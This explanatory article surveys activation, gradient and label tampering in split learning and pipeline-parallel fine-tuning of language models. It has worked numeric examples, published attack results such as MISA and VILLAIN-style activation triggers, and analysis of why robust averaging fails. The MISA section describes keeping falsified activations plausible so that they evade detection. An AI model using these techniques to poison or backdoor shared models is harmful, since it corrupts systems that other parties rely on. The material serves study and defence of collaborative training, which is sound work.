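# Activation Tampering in Split Learning and Collaborative Fine-Tuning of Language Models

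## What do the parties exchange when a model is trained in pieces?

Split learning trains one neural network whose layers sit on different computers, usually in different organisations. In its simplest form, a client, such as a hospital, holds the data and runs the first few layers, and a server runs the rest. The raw data never leave the client. The client sends the server the output of its last layer, and the server sends back the gradients the client needs to adjust its own weights. Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, set out the method with health care and finance in mind, and researchers now use it to fine-tune large language models. Pipeline parallelism is a similar method that splits a model into a longer chain of pieces so that machines too small to hold the whole model can train it together.

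Both methods depend on every party sending the numbers that the protocol prescribes. A dishonest party can send different numbers to spoil the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it. The receiver can do little to check what it gets, because it doesn't have the sender's data or, in most arrangements, the sender's layers. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of robust ways to verify the integrity of training among split learning's main limitations.

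### One training step

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. During training, the forward pass runs through the layers in order to produce a prediction, and a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the correct answer, called the label. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step against it. The chain rule of calculus lets the backward pass go layer by layer from the end, and each layer needs from later layers only the gradient of the loss with respect to its own output.

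The network can therefore be split in two at a point called the cut layer. The client's layers have weights θ_c and compute the function f_c, and the server's layers have weights θ_s and compute f_s. One training step runs as follows.

1. The client takes a batch of inputs x with labels y and computes the activations h = f_c(x; θ_c).
2. The client sends h and y to the server.
3. The server computes a prediction ŷ = f_s(h; θ_s) and the loss L = ℓ(ŷ, y).
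4. The server works backward through its layers to get ∂L/∂θ_s and ∂L/∂h, and updates its weights: θ_s ← θ_s − η ∂L/∂θ_s, where η is the learning rate.
5. The server sends ∂L/∂h, the returned gradient, to the client.
6. The client carries it back through its own layers, ∂L/∂θ_c = (∂h/∂θ_c)ᵀ ∂L/∂h, and updates θ_c in the same way.

Three things have crossed the network: h (which many papers call "smashed data"), y and ∂L/∂h.

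Suppose a model has two weights, w = 1 on the client and v = 3 on the server, and is trained on an input of 2 with a label of y = 5. The client sends h = 1 × 2 = 2. The server predicts ŷ = 3 × 2 = 6, which is 1 too high. If the loss is ½(ŷ − y)², the gradient for v is 1 × h = 2, and the gradient for h is 1 × v = 3. The server sends back the 3, and the client multiplies it by its input to get 6, the gradient for w. With a learning rate of 0.01, v falls to 2.98 and w to 0.94, and the next prediction for the same input is about 5.60. Each machine uses the number it receives to compute its update, so a false number from either one changes the other's weight.

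Splitting the model does not reduce accuracy when everyone is honest. Gupta and Raskar argue that applying f_c and then f_s is the same computation as applying the whole network, and that the same holds for the backward pass by the chain rule. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the split model reached 92.43% accuracy, compared with 92.45% for training on a single machine. On the much larger ImageNet set, both reached 57.1%.

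### Who holds the data, the labels and the weights

The two-part split above keeps the inputs private but gives the server the labels, and in medicine a label may be a diagnosis. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes a U-shaped split that avoids this by keeping both the first and last layers on the client and only the middle layers on the server. The client sends its activations to the server, the server sends back the output of the middle layers, and the client finishes the prediction and computes the loss against labels that never leave it. The client then sends the server the gradient for the server's output, and the server returns the gradient for the client's first activations. Each step therefore takes four transmissions instead of two, as Geng, Chen and Luo (2026) point out in *Just Talk Once*. Because the server computes no loss of its own,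 it depends on the client's gradient for its whole training signal, whereas in the two-part split the client depends on the server's.

In the original scheme, multiple clients take turns training. Each client must start from the weights that the previous one finished with, so the weights of the client-side layers are also passed between clients. In Gupta and Raskar's version, either a client uploads its encrypted weights for the next client to download, or the server gives the next client the address of the last one to train and the two connect directly. Their proof that split training matches ordinary training also holds for this relay, provided the data arrive in the same order. The relay is slow because only one client trains at a time. It also gives a dishonest client a second way to tamper with training, because the next client starts from whatever weights it passes on.

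Split federated learning removes the queue. In the design by Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020), in *SplitFed*, all clients compute activations in parallel and exchange them for gradients with a main server. A second machine, the fed server, periodically collects the client-side layers, averages them and sends the average back to everyone. The main server's own layers admit two treatments:

- In the first variant (SFLV1), the main server runs a separate copy of its layers for each client in parallel and then combines the results, giving each client a weight equal to its share of the data, n_k/n.
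- In the second (SFLV2), the main server keeps one copy and works through the clients' activations one client at a time in random order, updating after each.

The parties exchange the same messages in SFLV1 and SFLV2, but a dishonest client affects the server's layers differently. Under SFLV1 its influence is one share of an average, while under SFLV2 it is a full update that the next client's step builds on.

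All these arrangements are for clients that hold the same kind of record about different people. In vertical split learning, the parties instead hold different features of the same records. Vepakomma and colleagues give the example of a radiology centre with images and a pathology centre with test results for the same patients. Each centre runs its own first layers of the model, and a server concatenates the two sets of activations and trains the remaining layers on the result. In an example from Shabbir and colleagues, a bank and an online shop build a credit-scoring model together. Usually only one party holds the labels. A party without them sends activations, receives gradients, and may never learn what the model predicts.

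Pipeline parallelism divides a model among a longer chain of participants. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) defines a stage as a consecutive block of layers and writes the model as F = f_S ∘ … ∘ f_1, with each participant communicating only with the neighbouring stages. The technique began inside data centres, where one owner runs every machine. Over the internet, strangers run the stages, and those in the middle contribute computing power but hold neither data nor labels. Several machines usually replicate each stage, work on different batches and synchronise their weights, so a middle participant sends activations forward, gradients backward and weights to the other machines running its stage. According to *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan et al., 2026), workers in current frameworks of this kind exchange activations and gradients without verification.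 The paper's own study of attacks assumes that honest machines run the first and last stages, where the data and the loss are.

### How this differs from federated learning

Ordinary federated learning also keeps raw data on the clients' machines, but each client downloads the whole model, trains it on local data for one or more passes, and uploads the updated weights. The server averages the uploads and sends out the result for the next round. A client therefore communicates once per round, while a split-learning client communicates at every batch.

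Vepakomma and colleagues compared split learning with federated learning on image classifiers. With 100 clients, split learning cut each client's computation from 29.4 teraflops to about 0.15. In a second test, it used more bandwidth per client than federated learning when there were 100 clients (6 gigabytes against 3) but less when there were 500 (1.2 against 2.4).

For tampering, the kind of data exchanged matters more than the resources each method uses. Federated updates from different clients start from the same weights and have the same dimensions, so the server can compare them. Since it averages them anyway, it can also use an averaging rule that limits the influence of outliers. Activations in a pipeline go straight into the next stage without being averaged, and Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the standard federated defences do not apply there for that reason. Split federated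 learning averages the client-side layers but not the activations.

### What changes with a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and learns to predict the next token. The labels come from the text itself, so nobody has to annotate it. For the sentence "the cat sat down", the input "the cat sat" has the labels "cat sat down". Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, write this as y(t) = x(t+1), where y(t) is the label at position t and x(t+1) is the token at position t + 1. The loss is the sum of −log p(x(t+1)) over the positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

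So a client that sends its labels to the server has sent its text. With an image classifier the two-part split gives away a class number and keeps the picture; with a language model it gives away nearly everything. This is why many designs for language models use the U shape. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, for example, divide the 32 blocks of Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, so that the client has the first two and the last two and the server has the 28 between. (The paper goes on to show that a curious server can still reconstruct much of the text from the activations and gradients.)

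The client sends one vector per token, so each transmission for a batch of eight 128-token texts contains 1,024 vectors. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the blocks of a language model all have the same width, so moving the cut does not make the messages smaller.

Most of these systems use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead of retraining all the weights. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds a small trainable correction BA, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B usually starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before the correction was added.

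LoRA reduces how much the parties store, update and average, but not the size of the activations and gradients that cross the cut at every step. It also limits the lasting effects of a falsified message to the adapters, because the other matrices are frozen. Some designs go further, such as the protocol by Jin and colleagues, which trains only the client's layers at the two ends of the model and none of the server's middle layers. A false activation therefore cannot alter the server's weights, but a client can still corrupt the layers it uploads for averaging.

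### Why organisations split a model at all

The most obvious reason to train a model in pieces is memory. Geng and colleagues estimate that full training at 16-bit precision needs roughly 16 gigabytes per billion parameters. A seven-billion-parameter model would need about 112 gigabytes, and one of the phones in their comparison has 8. LoRA reduces the memory needed, but the device must still load the frozen weights.

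The other reasons for splitting a model concern ownership. Hospitals and law firms hold text that they may not be able to send to a vendor, and the vendor may regard its weights as a trade secret and refuse to share them. A split lets each side keep most of what it wants to protect. In the pipelines, the reason for protecting the weights is different. Long and colleagues argue that volunteers will not pay to train a large model unless they can later charge for its use, and that they can charge only if no participant ever holds a full copy.

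Recent client–server systems are mostly research software. *VFLAIR-LLM*, an open library by Gu, Fan and colleagues (2025), supports two-part and U-shaped splits for 16 types of language model. It lets each party choose between full fine-tuning and LoRA for its own layers. *SplitLite* (2026) puts adapters on both sides of the cut. The server averages its own set at every step and the clients' set at longer intervals.

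The system by Geng and colleagues, which they ran on real phones and small developer boards, changes what the client sends. The client sends the server the correct token's embedding (a vector that represents the token) instead of the token's number. The server computes the loss from that embedding, which removes the extra round trip in the U-shaped setup. In a "one-shot" mode, the clients upload their activations once and go offline while the server keeps training on the stored copies. The server therefore uses those activations, including any that a client tampered with, for the rest of the run.

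Pipelines among strangers have gone further in practice, although they remain the exception. Most decentralised training still gives every node a full copy of the model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. The company Pluralis runs a system called Agora in which volunteers' machines each host one stage. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists three public runs, Node0-7.5B in September 2025, Pluralis-8B in May 2026 and Pluralis-13B in September 2026. Pluralis-8B trained on by far the most tokens, 532 billion. According to the system's technical paper, *Agora* (2026), that run lasted 40 days and split the model's 32 blocks into seven stages, with six blocks in each of the first and last stages and four in each of the five between. Another project, described in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), pays participants through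 the Bittensor cryptocurrency network for the layers they train and uses validators to audit the work.

### What a dishonest party could falsify

Activation tampering means sending activations other than the prescribed ones, and gradient tampering means doing the same with gradients. Label manipulation means changing the labels used to compute the loss. *Pigeon-SL* (Park, Quek and Seo, 2025) studies all three as attacks by a malicious client. In its version of gradient tampering, the client receives a correct gradient and distorts it before updating its own layers, so the first false message is the set of damaged layers it passes to the next client.

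The attacker may aim to sabotage the model, making all of it worse, or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, called the trigger, is present. The trigger might be a small patch of pixels in an image or an unusual phrase in text.

A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If the model assigns 950 of 1,000 triggered test images to the attacker's chosen class, the attack success rate is 95%. A backdoor is hard to notice when clean accuracy stays close to that of an honestly trained model. The success rate needs a baseline because, in a balanced test with ten classes, an accurate model that ignores the trigger will still score about 10% if the tester includes images that already belong to the chosen class.

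The table lists what each party could falsify under each protocol. Any party with trainable layers could also privately distort its own updates, which would affect the other parties through the activations or gradients it later sends and any weights it shares.

| Arrangement | Client, or party with data | Server, or other party |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part split | Activations; labels | Returned gradient |
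| U-shaped split | Activations from its first layers; the gradient that it sends up from its last layers, including by way of false labels in its own loss | Activations that it sends back to the client; returned gradient |
| Sequential clients | As in the split they use, plus the client-side weights for the next client | As in the split they use, plus the address of the client whose weights come next, where the server supplies it |
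| Split federated learning (SFLV1 and SFLV2) | Activations; labels, if the server computes the loss; client-side weights for averaging | Main server: returned gradient. Fed server: averaged client-side weights |
| Vertical split learning | Party without labels: activations for its own features | Label holder: labels. Server: the gradient that it returns to each party |
| Pipeline parallelism | First stage: input data and first activations. Last stage: labels, loss and the first gradient sent backward | Middle stage: activations sent forward; gradients sent backward; weights shared with replicas of the same stage |
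| Ordinary federated learning | Whole-model update | Averaged model for the next round |

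## How does tampering with exchanged tensors differ from data poisoning?

Data poisoning means corrupting the training examples and then running the training computation honestly. Tampering leaves the examples alone and falsifies the tensors (arrays of numbers) that the parties send each other during training. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction for federated learning, between a data poisoner, which fabricates a dataset but otherwise follows the protocol, and a gradient attacker, which sends a gradient of its own choosing at every step.

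Papers on split learning use the terms less consistently. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, classify changes to the dataset as data poisoning and changes to activations or gradients as model poisoning. Xie and Lyu, in *HealSplit*, count false activations and even false weights as data poisoning. *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) separates data-level attacks from representation-level attacks, in which a client alters its activations but not its raw inputs. This last distinction is the most useful because the two kinds of attack need different access and can change the model's weights in different ways.

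### Which weights each false message reaches

In a two-part split, let e stand for ∂L/∂ŷ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. The three gradients in the training step are then:

- for the server's weights, ∂L/∂θ_s = (∂ŷ/∂θ_s)ᵀ e
- for the activations, ∂L/∂h = (∂ŷ/∂h)ᵀ e, which the server returns to the client
- for the client's weights, ∂L/∂θ_c = (∂h/∂θ_c)ᵀ ∂L/∂h

If the client sends a false activation, the server uses it to compute the prediction, which changes e, and to evaluate ∂ŷ/∂θ_s and ∂ŷ/∂h. This corrupts both the server's own weight update and the gradient it returns. The false activation therefore affects the updates to every trainable weight on both sides of the cut, although a dishonest client can ignore the returned gradient and update its own layers however it likes.

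A false label changes only e. Since e appears in all three gradients, the label also affects the update to every trainable weight, but the other factors in the gradients keep their correct values. If the model has a single output, e is a single number, so a false label can only enlarge, shrink or reverse the update that the correct label would have produced for that example.

A false gradient returned to the client corrupts only the client's weights at first, because the server has already computed its own update. The server is affected from the next step onward, when the client sends activations from its damaged layers. In a U-shaped split, the client also sends a gradient to the server. Falsifying that gradient corrupts the server's middle layers and, through the gradient the server then returns, the client's first layers.

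The same reasoning applies to pipelines. Dolatabadi and colleagues explain that false activations affect the forward pass of all later layers and the backward pass of all layers, while false gradients affect only the layers before them. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 128 machines. A quarter of the machines at each stage were malicious, and only some of those were active at once. The final validation loss was 3.82 without an attack. Replacing activations with zeros raised it to 11.76, but replacing gradients with zeros raised it only to 3.94.

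Reach alone does not determine how much harm tampering does, however. Vectors of ones did more harm as gradients (a loss of 10.63) than as activations (7.78). Honest activations are orders of magnitude larger than honest gradients in these models, so a likely reason is that a vector of ones is very large for a gradient.

### A worked example

Suppose a client has one weight, w, and a server has one weight, v. The client receives an input x and computes h = ReLU(wx), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The server predicts vh, and the loss is ½(vh − y)², where y is the target. In this example, w = v = x = 1, y = 2, and the learning rate is 0.1.

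In an honest step, the client sends h = 1 and the server predicts 1, which is 1 too low. The gradient for v is −1 × h = −1, and the gradient for h is −1 × v = −1. Both weights rise to 1.1. The table compares this with three kinds of tampering.

| What happens | Prediction | Gradient the client receives | New v | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest step | 1 | −1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Client sends h = −1 | −1 | −3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
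| Client changes the label to −2 | 1 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Server reverses only the returned gradient | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

When the client sends −1, the server's prediction is 3 too low. The gradient for v is −3 × −1 = 3, so v falls to 0.7. The gradient for h is −3 × 1 = −3, and the client's real input is still 1, so the client raises w to 1.3. The model predicted 1 for this input before the step. After an honest step, it predicts 1.21, closer to the target of 2. It instead predicts 0.91 after a step with the false activation alone, 0.49 with the false label alone, and 0.99 with the reversed gradient alone.

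Data poisoning cannot produce that message, because no input makes the ReLU output −1, but it can produce the same change in v. A poisoned input of x = 3 gives h = 3 and a prediction that is 1 too high, so the gradient for v is again 3 and v again falls to 0.7.

If a model starts with w = v, no dataset can make the two weights differ, whatever its labels and however many poisoned examples or training steps are used. For a positive input, the gradient for v is (vh − y)wx and the gradient for w is (vh − y)vx, which are equal when w = v. An input of zero or less changes neither weight. The false activation and the reversed gradient each make the weights differ in one step.

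However, a poisoner who only wanted the model to predict 0.91 could achieve that with different values of w and v, both about 0.954. Data poisoning may therefore do the same harm as a tampered message even when it cannot produce that message.

### When the two attacks coincide

Suppose the client's real input is x = 1 but the client sends h = 3, the activation that the poisoned input x = 3 would have produced. The server receives the same activation and label as it would from a data poisoner, so it makes the same update, v = 0.7, and returns the same gradient, 1. In general, if a false activation equals f_c(x′; θ_c) for some input x′ and the label is the same, the server makes the same update as it would for x′ and cannot tell from that exchange which attack took place.

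The client's update can still differ, because the client multiplies the returned gradient by ∂h/∂θ_c at the input it actually used. With x = 3, w falls to 0.7, but with a real input of 1 and a false message of 3, it falls only to 0.9. A malicious client could remove this difference by computing its update as if the input had been 3. It can therefore imitate any data poisoning attack on its own examples, so tampering is at least as powerful as data poisoning for a client that can do both.

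### Access and timing

An attacker who tampers with exchanged tensors has to control a machine that takes part in the training, but a data poisoner does not. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that data poisoning works even when users hand their data to a trusted central machine that does all the computing, and that fake accounts on a web platform can be enough to supply the data.

Some participants, such as a split-learning server or a middle stage in a pipeline, have no data to poison. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) assume in *Position* that the data owner runs the first and last stages of a pipeline, so a malicious stage in between can falsify only activations and gradients. A malicious client has both options, and the threat model in *SecureSplit* (2026) allows it either to poison its local data or to embed triggers in the activations it sends.

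A server can also alter an activation after receiving it. In the worked example, suppose the client honestly sends h = 1 and the server replaces it with −1 before running its own layers. The weights end at v = 0.7 and w = 1.3, just as they do when the client sends the false value. In a two-part split, the client never sees the activation that the server used, only the resulting gradient, which is −3 instead of −1.

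In a model this small, a client that knew the server's formula could detect the change, because (v − 2)v is never below −1. A real server has many layers with weights the client cannot see, so the client has no simple bound to check. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (2023) describes two attacks of this general kind, one using a surrogate client and the other an autoencoder, a network that encodes its input and reconstructs it. Both work through the activations the server receives and the gradients it sends back.

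Timing is another difference. Gradient attackers usually recompute their attack at each step, whereas data poisoners usually craft their data once (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024, *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*). A tampering client in split learning gets feedback after every batch, because each returned gradient carries some information about the server's current layers.

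This advantage comes from controlling the client and does not depend on falsifying tensors. A client that controls its own dataset can also change the examples between batches, which an outsider who has slipped a few bad records into a hospital's database usually cannot do. In the one-shot mode of the system by Geng and colleagues, even a malicious client loses the advantage, because it uploads its activations once and then goes offline.

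### What each attack can send

A tampering client can send any point in the activation space, whereas data poisoning can only produce activations that the client's honest layers would compute from some input. For a language model, those activations are a very restricted set. A model that reads from left to right computes the activation at the first position from the first token alone, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and fixed weights, that activation can take at most 32,000 values in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Later positions have many more possible values, but the number is still finite if texts have a maximum length.

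Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a related result about activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. They show that, almost surely, no prompt produces the steered activations. The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from a given prompt as a function of the model's weights. If the model uses smooth activation functions, this distance is an analytic function, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so if the weights are drawn at random, the two activations match with probability zero. An earlier result extends this to models after ordinary training.

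The theorem covers random steering vectors and the usual kind, which researchers compute by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. An attacker could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations at the next token would then almost surely differ.

Mishra and colleagues also tested three open models with an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations token by token. It found no prompt that matched the steered activations. The work concerns finished models rather than split training, and the theorem rules out only exact matches. Still, the result closely parallels the case of the ReLU that cannot output −1.

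The extra damage this freedom allows depends on the model. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that data poisoning and gradient attacks are equivalent in a form of federated learning where each user's loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. If a converging gradient attack can steer the shared model to a target, some dataset can bring the model as close to that target as the attacker likes, and the reverse also holds. Neural networks do not satisfy the convexity condition, and neither does the two-weight example, whose loss is ½(vw − 2)² for x = 1 and positive w.

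Bouaziz and colleagues compared the two attacks on neural networks, letting both attackers recompute at every step. They generated malicious gradients and searched for images that would induce similar ones. On CIFAR-10, with plain gradient descent and ordinary averaging, poisoned images making up 1% of each batch caused three of four runs to diverge.

The result was very different with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update. False gradients at 1% still cut the best validation accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Poisoned images at 20% left it above 61%, compared with 67% without an attack. Poisoning also became less effective as the researchers restricted the images, first to valid pixel values and then to close copies of real photographs. They falsified weight gradients rather than activations at a cut, so the experiment bears on split learning only by analogy.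 It suggests that data poisoning can sometimes be as destructive as tampering but is much less reliable.

### Triggers and traces

In an ordinary poisoning backdoor, the trigger is part of the input, and the client's honest layers turn it into an activation. Once the model is in use, anyone who can submit an input can set off the backdoor. A tamperer can instead put the trigger directly into the activation, as in the VILLAIN attack that *ProtoGuard-SL* cites. The server's layers then learn to respond to a pattern in the activation. To use the backdoor, the attacker must still be able to alter activations at the cut or find an input that produces a similar enough pattern.

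This matters if the owner later reassembles the language model and offers it to users through a text box. The theorem by Mishra and colleagues suggests that no prompt would reproduce the trigger exactly. The backdoor could still do harm, because it may also respond to patterns near its trigger, and some prompt might come close enough.

The two attacks require different audits. An auditor who inspects a poisoned dataset may find mislabelled pictures or a strange recurring phrase. A tamperer's dataset can be clean, so the auditor needs to recompute the activations from the data and compare them with what the client sent. Recomputation would not catch a data poisoner, who, as Farhadkhani and colleagues observe, can hand over the whole dataset, prove that every calculation was correct and still insist that the data are honest. This defence is especially hard to rebut in areas such as content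 moderation, where people disagree about the right label.

In split learning, the server usually cannot carry out either audit. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) lists lack of access to the data first among the challenges for a defence, and Khan and Michalas add that the server cannot independently verify the labels.

Both attacks leave their effects in the trained weights. Poisoned records also stay in the dataset, where they can corrupt later models trained on it. A false activation normally disappears after the step that used it, unless a party logged the messages. Honest parties who retrain from clean weights on the same data will get a clean model after tampering but not after data poisoning.

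### Where label manipulation fits

Labels are part of the dataset, but in a two-part split the client also sends them to the server. A client can flip a label in its files, which is data poisoning, or change it while sending it. The server receives the same altered label in both cases.

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes the attacker's options as nested sets. An attacker who sends gradients directly can choose any vector. One who poisons data can produce only gradients that come from some permitted example, and one who changes only labels is limited to gradients that come from the existing inputs. The analysis uses softmax regression, a single-layer classifier. The gradient for the weights of class j from one example is (p_j − t_j)x, where p_j is the predicted probability of the class and t_j is 1 if the label is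 j and 0 otherwise. A false label therefore changes only the multiplier of x.

Even this narrow choice can do serious damage. At each round, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi chose the flips that most opposed the honest gradient. On two datasets of small images, these flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips. For a fixed number of flips, choosing from a large pool of examples helped the attacker more than flipping a larger share of a small pool. The attacker in these tests could see all the model's weights and gradients, which a split-learning client cannot.

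Label changes are harder to classify for language models because the labels repeat the input text. If the input is "the cat sat" and the labels are "cat sat down", a client could change the label "sat" to "ran" but leave "sat" in the input. No single text produces that combination, so the change is not strictly data poisoning. However, the attacker gains little over ordinary poisoning, because a poisoned text containing "the cat ran" would teach the model the same false continuation.

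In a U-shaped split, a false label reaches the server only through the gradient that the client sends. Rieger and colleagues note that the client can also replace the loss function, because it computes the loss. The server receives a gradient whether the client used a false label, replaced the loss function or altered the gradient directly.

### Why robust averaging does not transfer directly

A federated server can limit the influence of outliers by taking the median of the clients' updates instead of the mean, or by discarding the most extreme values before averaging. If three clients send updates of −1.0, −0.9 and 3.0 for the same weight, the median is −0.9 and the false 3.0 has little effect. These methods work because the clients are all estimating the same quantity.

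Activations from different clients describe different inputs, so they are not estimates of a common quantity. If three clients send 0.2, 1.3 and 4.1 for three different photographs, the median is the value for one of the photographs, and the server would be wrong to pair it with the labels of the other two. Lu and colleagues argue that activations vary more with the training data than gradients do, so defences based on averages cannot preserve accuracy. Many pipelines also have only one machine at each stage, so the next stage has nothing to compare a suspicious activation with and has to rely on its predecessor. A defence for a pipeline would also have to check every exchange between stages, whereas a federated server checks one upload per client in each round.

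When clients take turns training, even their weight updates are hard to compare. Rieger and colleagues point out that two clients with identical data can produce different updates if they start from different weights. If the server discovers a malicious client only at the end of a round, it has to discard the work of every client that trained after it. Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues (2025) add in *ZORRO* that each party sees only part of the model, so an inspector may be looking at layers that reveal little about the attack.

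Robust averaging is still useful wherever a system averages weights or their gradients. Split federated learning does this for the client-side layers, and pipelines do it across machines that run the same stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues replaced the ordinary averaging in a pipeline with two robust rules and found that using these rules alongside their own checks on activations and gradients did not significantly affect convergence. They treat the two defences as complementary because robust averaging protects the exchange between copies of a stage but does not check the messages between stages.

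Where robust averaging applies, it can still miss an attack that stays within the range of honest updates. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi designed their label flips for ordinary averaging, but the flips also damaged small image classifiers that used the median or a trimmed mean. The damage approached that of Little is Enough, a well-known attack that hides false gradients within the normal spread of honest ones. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi attribute this to how each malicious update was produced: it came from real inputs with valid labels, so it could stay close enough to the honest updates to escape the filter.

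## Can a malicious client ruin training?

A malicious client can seriously damage a shared model, sometimes just by using false labels. The published experiments use small image and heartbeat classifiers, and their results range from a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy to a model that learns nothing. The damage depends largely on how many clients are malicious and on whether the server averages the clients' updates or applies them one client at a time.

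### Choosing false labels

Label flipping requires no knowledge of the model. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, compared three ways of choosing the wrong labels:

- A targeted attack relabels every example of one class as another class.
- A distance-based attack also corrupts one class, but it looks for the training example that differs most from the one being relabelled and copies its label. If the image farthest from a handwritten 1 is a 5, the 1 becomes a 5. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels.
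- An untargeted attack gives all the client's examples the same label.

The experiments used ten clients for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and five clients for a set of heartbeat recordings in five classes. The table shows percentage accuracy when 40% of clients were malicious.

| Data and number of client-side layers | No attack | Targeted | Distance-based | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
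| Digits, 2 layers | 96.46 | 91.35 | 90.77 | 89.86 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 96.54 | 90.58 | 88.56 | 86.06 |
| Heartbeats, 2 layers | 88.87 | 83.19 | 76.67 | 33.87 |
| Heartbeats, 3 layers | 88.89 | 82.62 | 75.46 | 26.50 |

With 20% malicious clients, none of the attacks reduced the digit models' accuracy by as much as two percentage points. The heartbeat model with three client-side layers was more fragile. One malicious client out of five reduced its accuracy to 75% with the untargeted attack and to 79.77% with the distance-based one.

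The untargeted attack did the most damage when 40% of clients were malicious, but it also changed far more labels. If the ten digits are equally common, relabelling one digit at those clients changes about 4% of all training labels, while giving every example the same label changes about 36%. The targeted and distance-based attacks are easier to compare fairly because both corrupt one class. Choosing the new label by distance lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 7.2 points more than the targeted attack did.

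Overall accuracy can also hide damage to one class. An earlier version of the study, Zahir Ismail and Shukla (2023), *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning*, includes results for each digit. Under the targeted attack on the two-layer digit model, precision for the digit 1 fell from 0.98 to 0.61, so about four in ten of the images the model labelled 1 were other digits. Overall accuracy was still above 91%.

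All the attacks at 40% did more harm when the client had more layers. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla attribute this to the larger client-side part giving the attacker more room. This makes sense for an attack on the client's weights, but it is less obvious for label flipping, because a false label affects the update to every trainable weight wherever the model is split.

### Averaging clients or taking them in turn

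*Data Poisoning Attack by Label Flipping on SplitFed Learning* (Gajbhiye, Singh and Gupta, 2023) reports that accuracy could drop drastically when 10% of clients were malicious. Shabbir and colleagues quote figures for CIFAR-10 that appear to come from the same experiments. Class recall, the share of a class's examples that the model recognises, fell by 12.58% when 10% of clients were malicious and by up to 47.31% when half were. Recall for one class can fall much further than overall accuracy, so these figures don't necessarily conflict with the small losses on MNIST.

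Gajbhiye and colleagues also compared the two variants of split federated learning under targeted flipping. SFLV1, which averages the clients' results, was usually more robust than SFLV2, which processes the clients one at a time. They found that untargeted flipping reduced overall accuracy more than targeted flipping, and Zahir-Ismail and Shukla later found the same.

A small example suggests why SFLV2 might be weaker. Suppose the server has one weight and there are ten clients. The nine honest clients' data pull the weight towards a target of 1, and the malicious client's labels pull it towards −1. Each client's turn moves the weight halfway to that client's target.

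Under SFLV1, all ten clients start from the same weight and the server averages the results, so the weight settles at 0.8. Under SFLV2, the result depends on the order of the clients. If the malicious client goes last, it moves the weight from close to 1 to about 0. If it goes first, the nine honest clients then bring the weight back to about 0.998 by the end of the round.

The average under SFLV2 over all ten possible positions is also about 0.8. In this example, averaging spreads the attacker's influence evenly over the rounds without reducing it. Without averaging, the attacker has little effect in many rounds and a very large effect in a few, and training may stop after one of those few. That would fit the finding that SFLV1 was more robust in most cases but not all.

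### Tampering with activations and weights

A client can also falsify the activations themselves. Xie and Lyu call this smashed poisoning and write the false activation as z′ = g(x) + δ, where g(x) is the activation the protocol prescribes and δ is the client's perturbation. A random δ only adds noise. The client can choose a more effective δ by using the returned gradients, which show what change to the activations would have raised the loss. Because the gradient for a batch arrives only after the client has sent that batch's activations, the client has to rely on gradients from earlier batches.

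*MISA* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2023) argues that malicious clients can reach the server's layers by sending false activations, a route that earlier work overlooked. Researchers at first thought that splitting the model protected it from malicious clients. *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (2022) tested attacks in which clients upload false weights to the fed server, and found them less effective than in federated learning because the clients lack the complete model. *MISA* puts the claimed improvement in robustness at a factor of five.

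The MISA attack falsifies two messages at once. The first is the activations. The client moves each activation close to the average for its class, then shifts it by a fixed number of standard deviations. The result stays within a plausible range but pulls the server's layers in the wrong direction. The client also keeps a little of each original activation, because a batch of identical vectors would be easy to spot.

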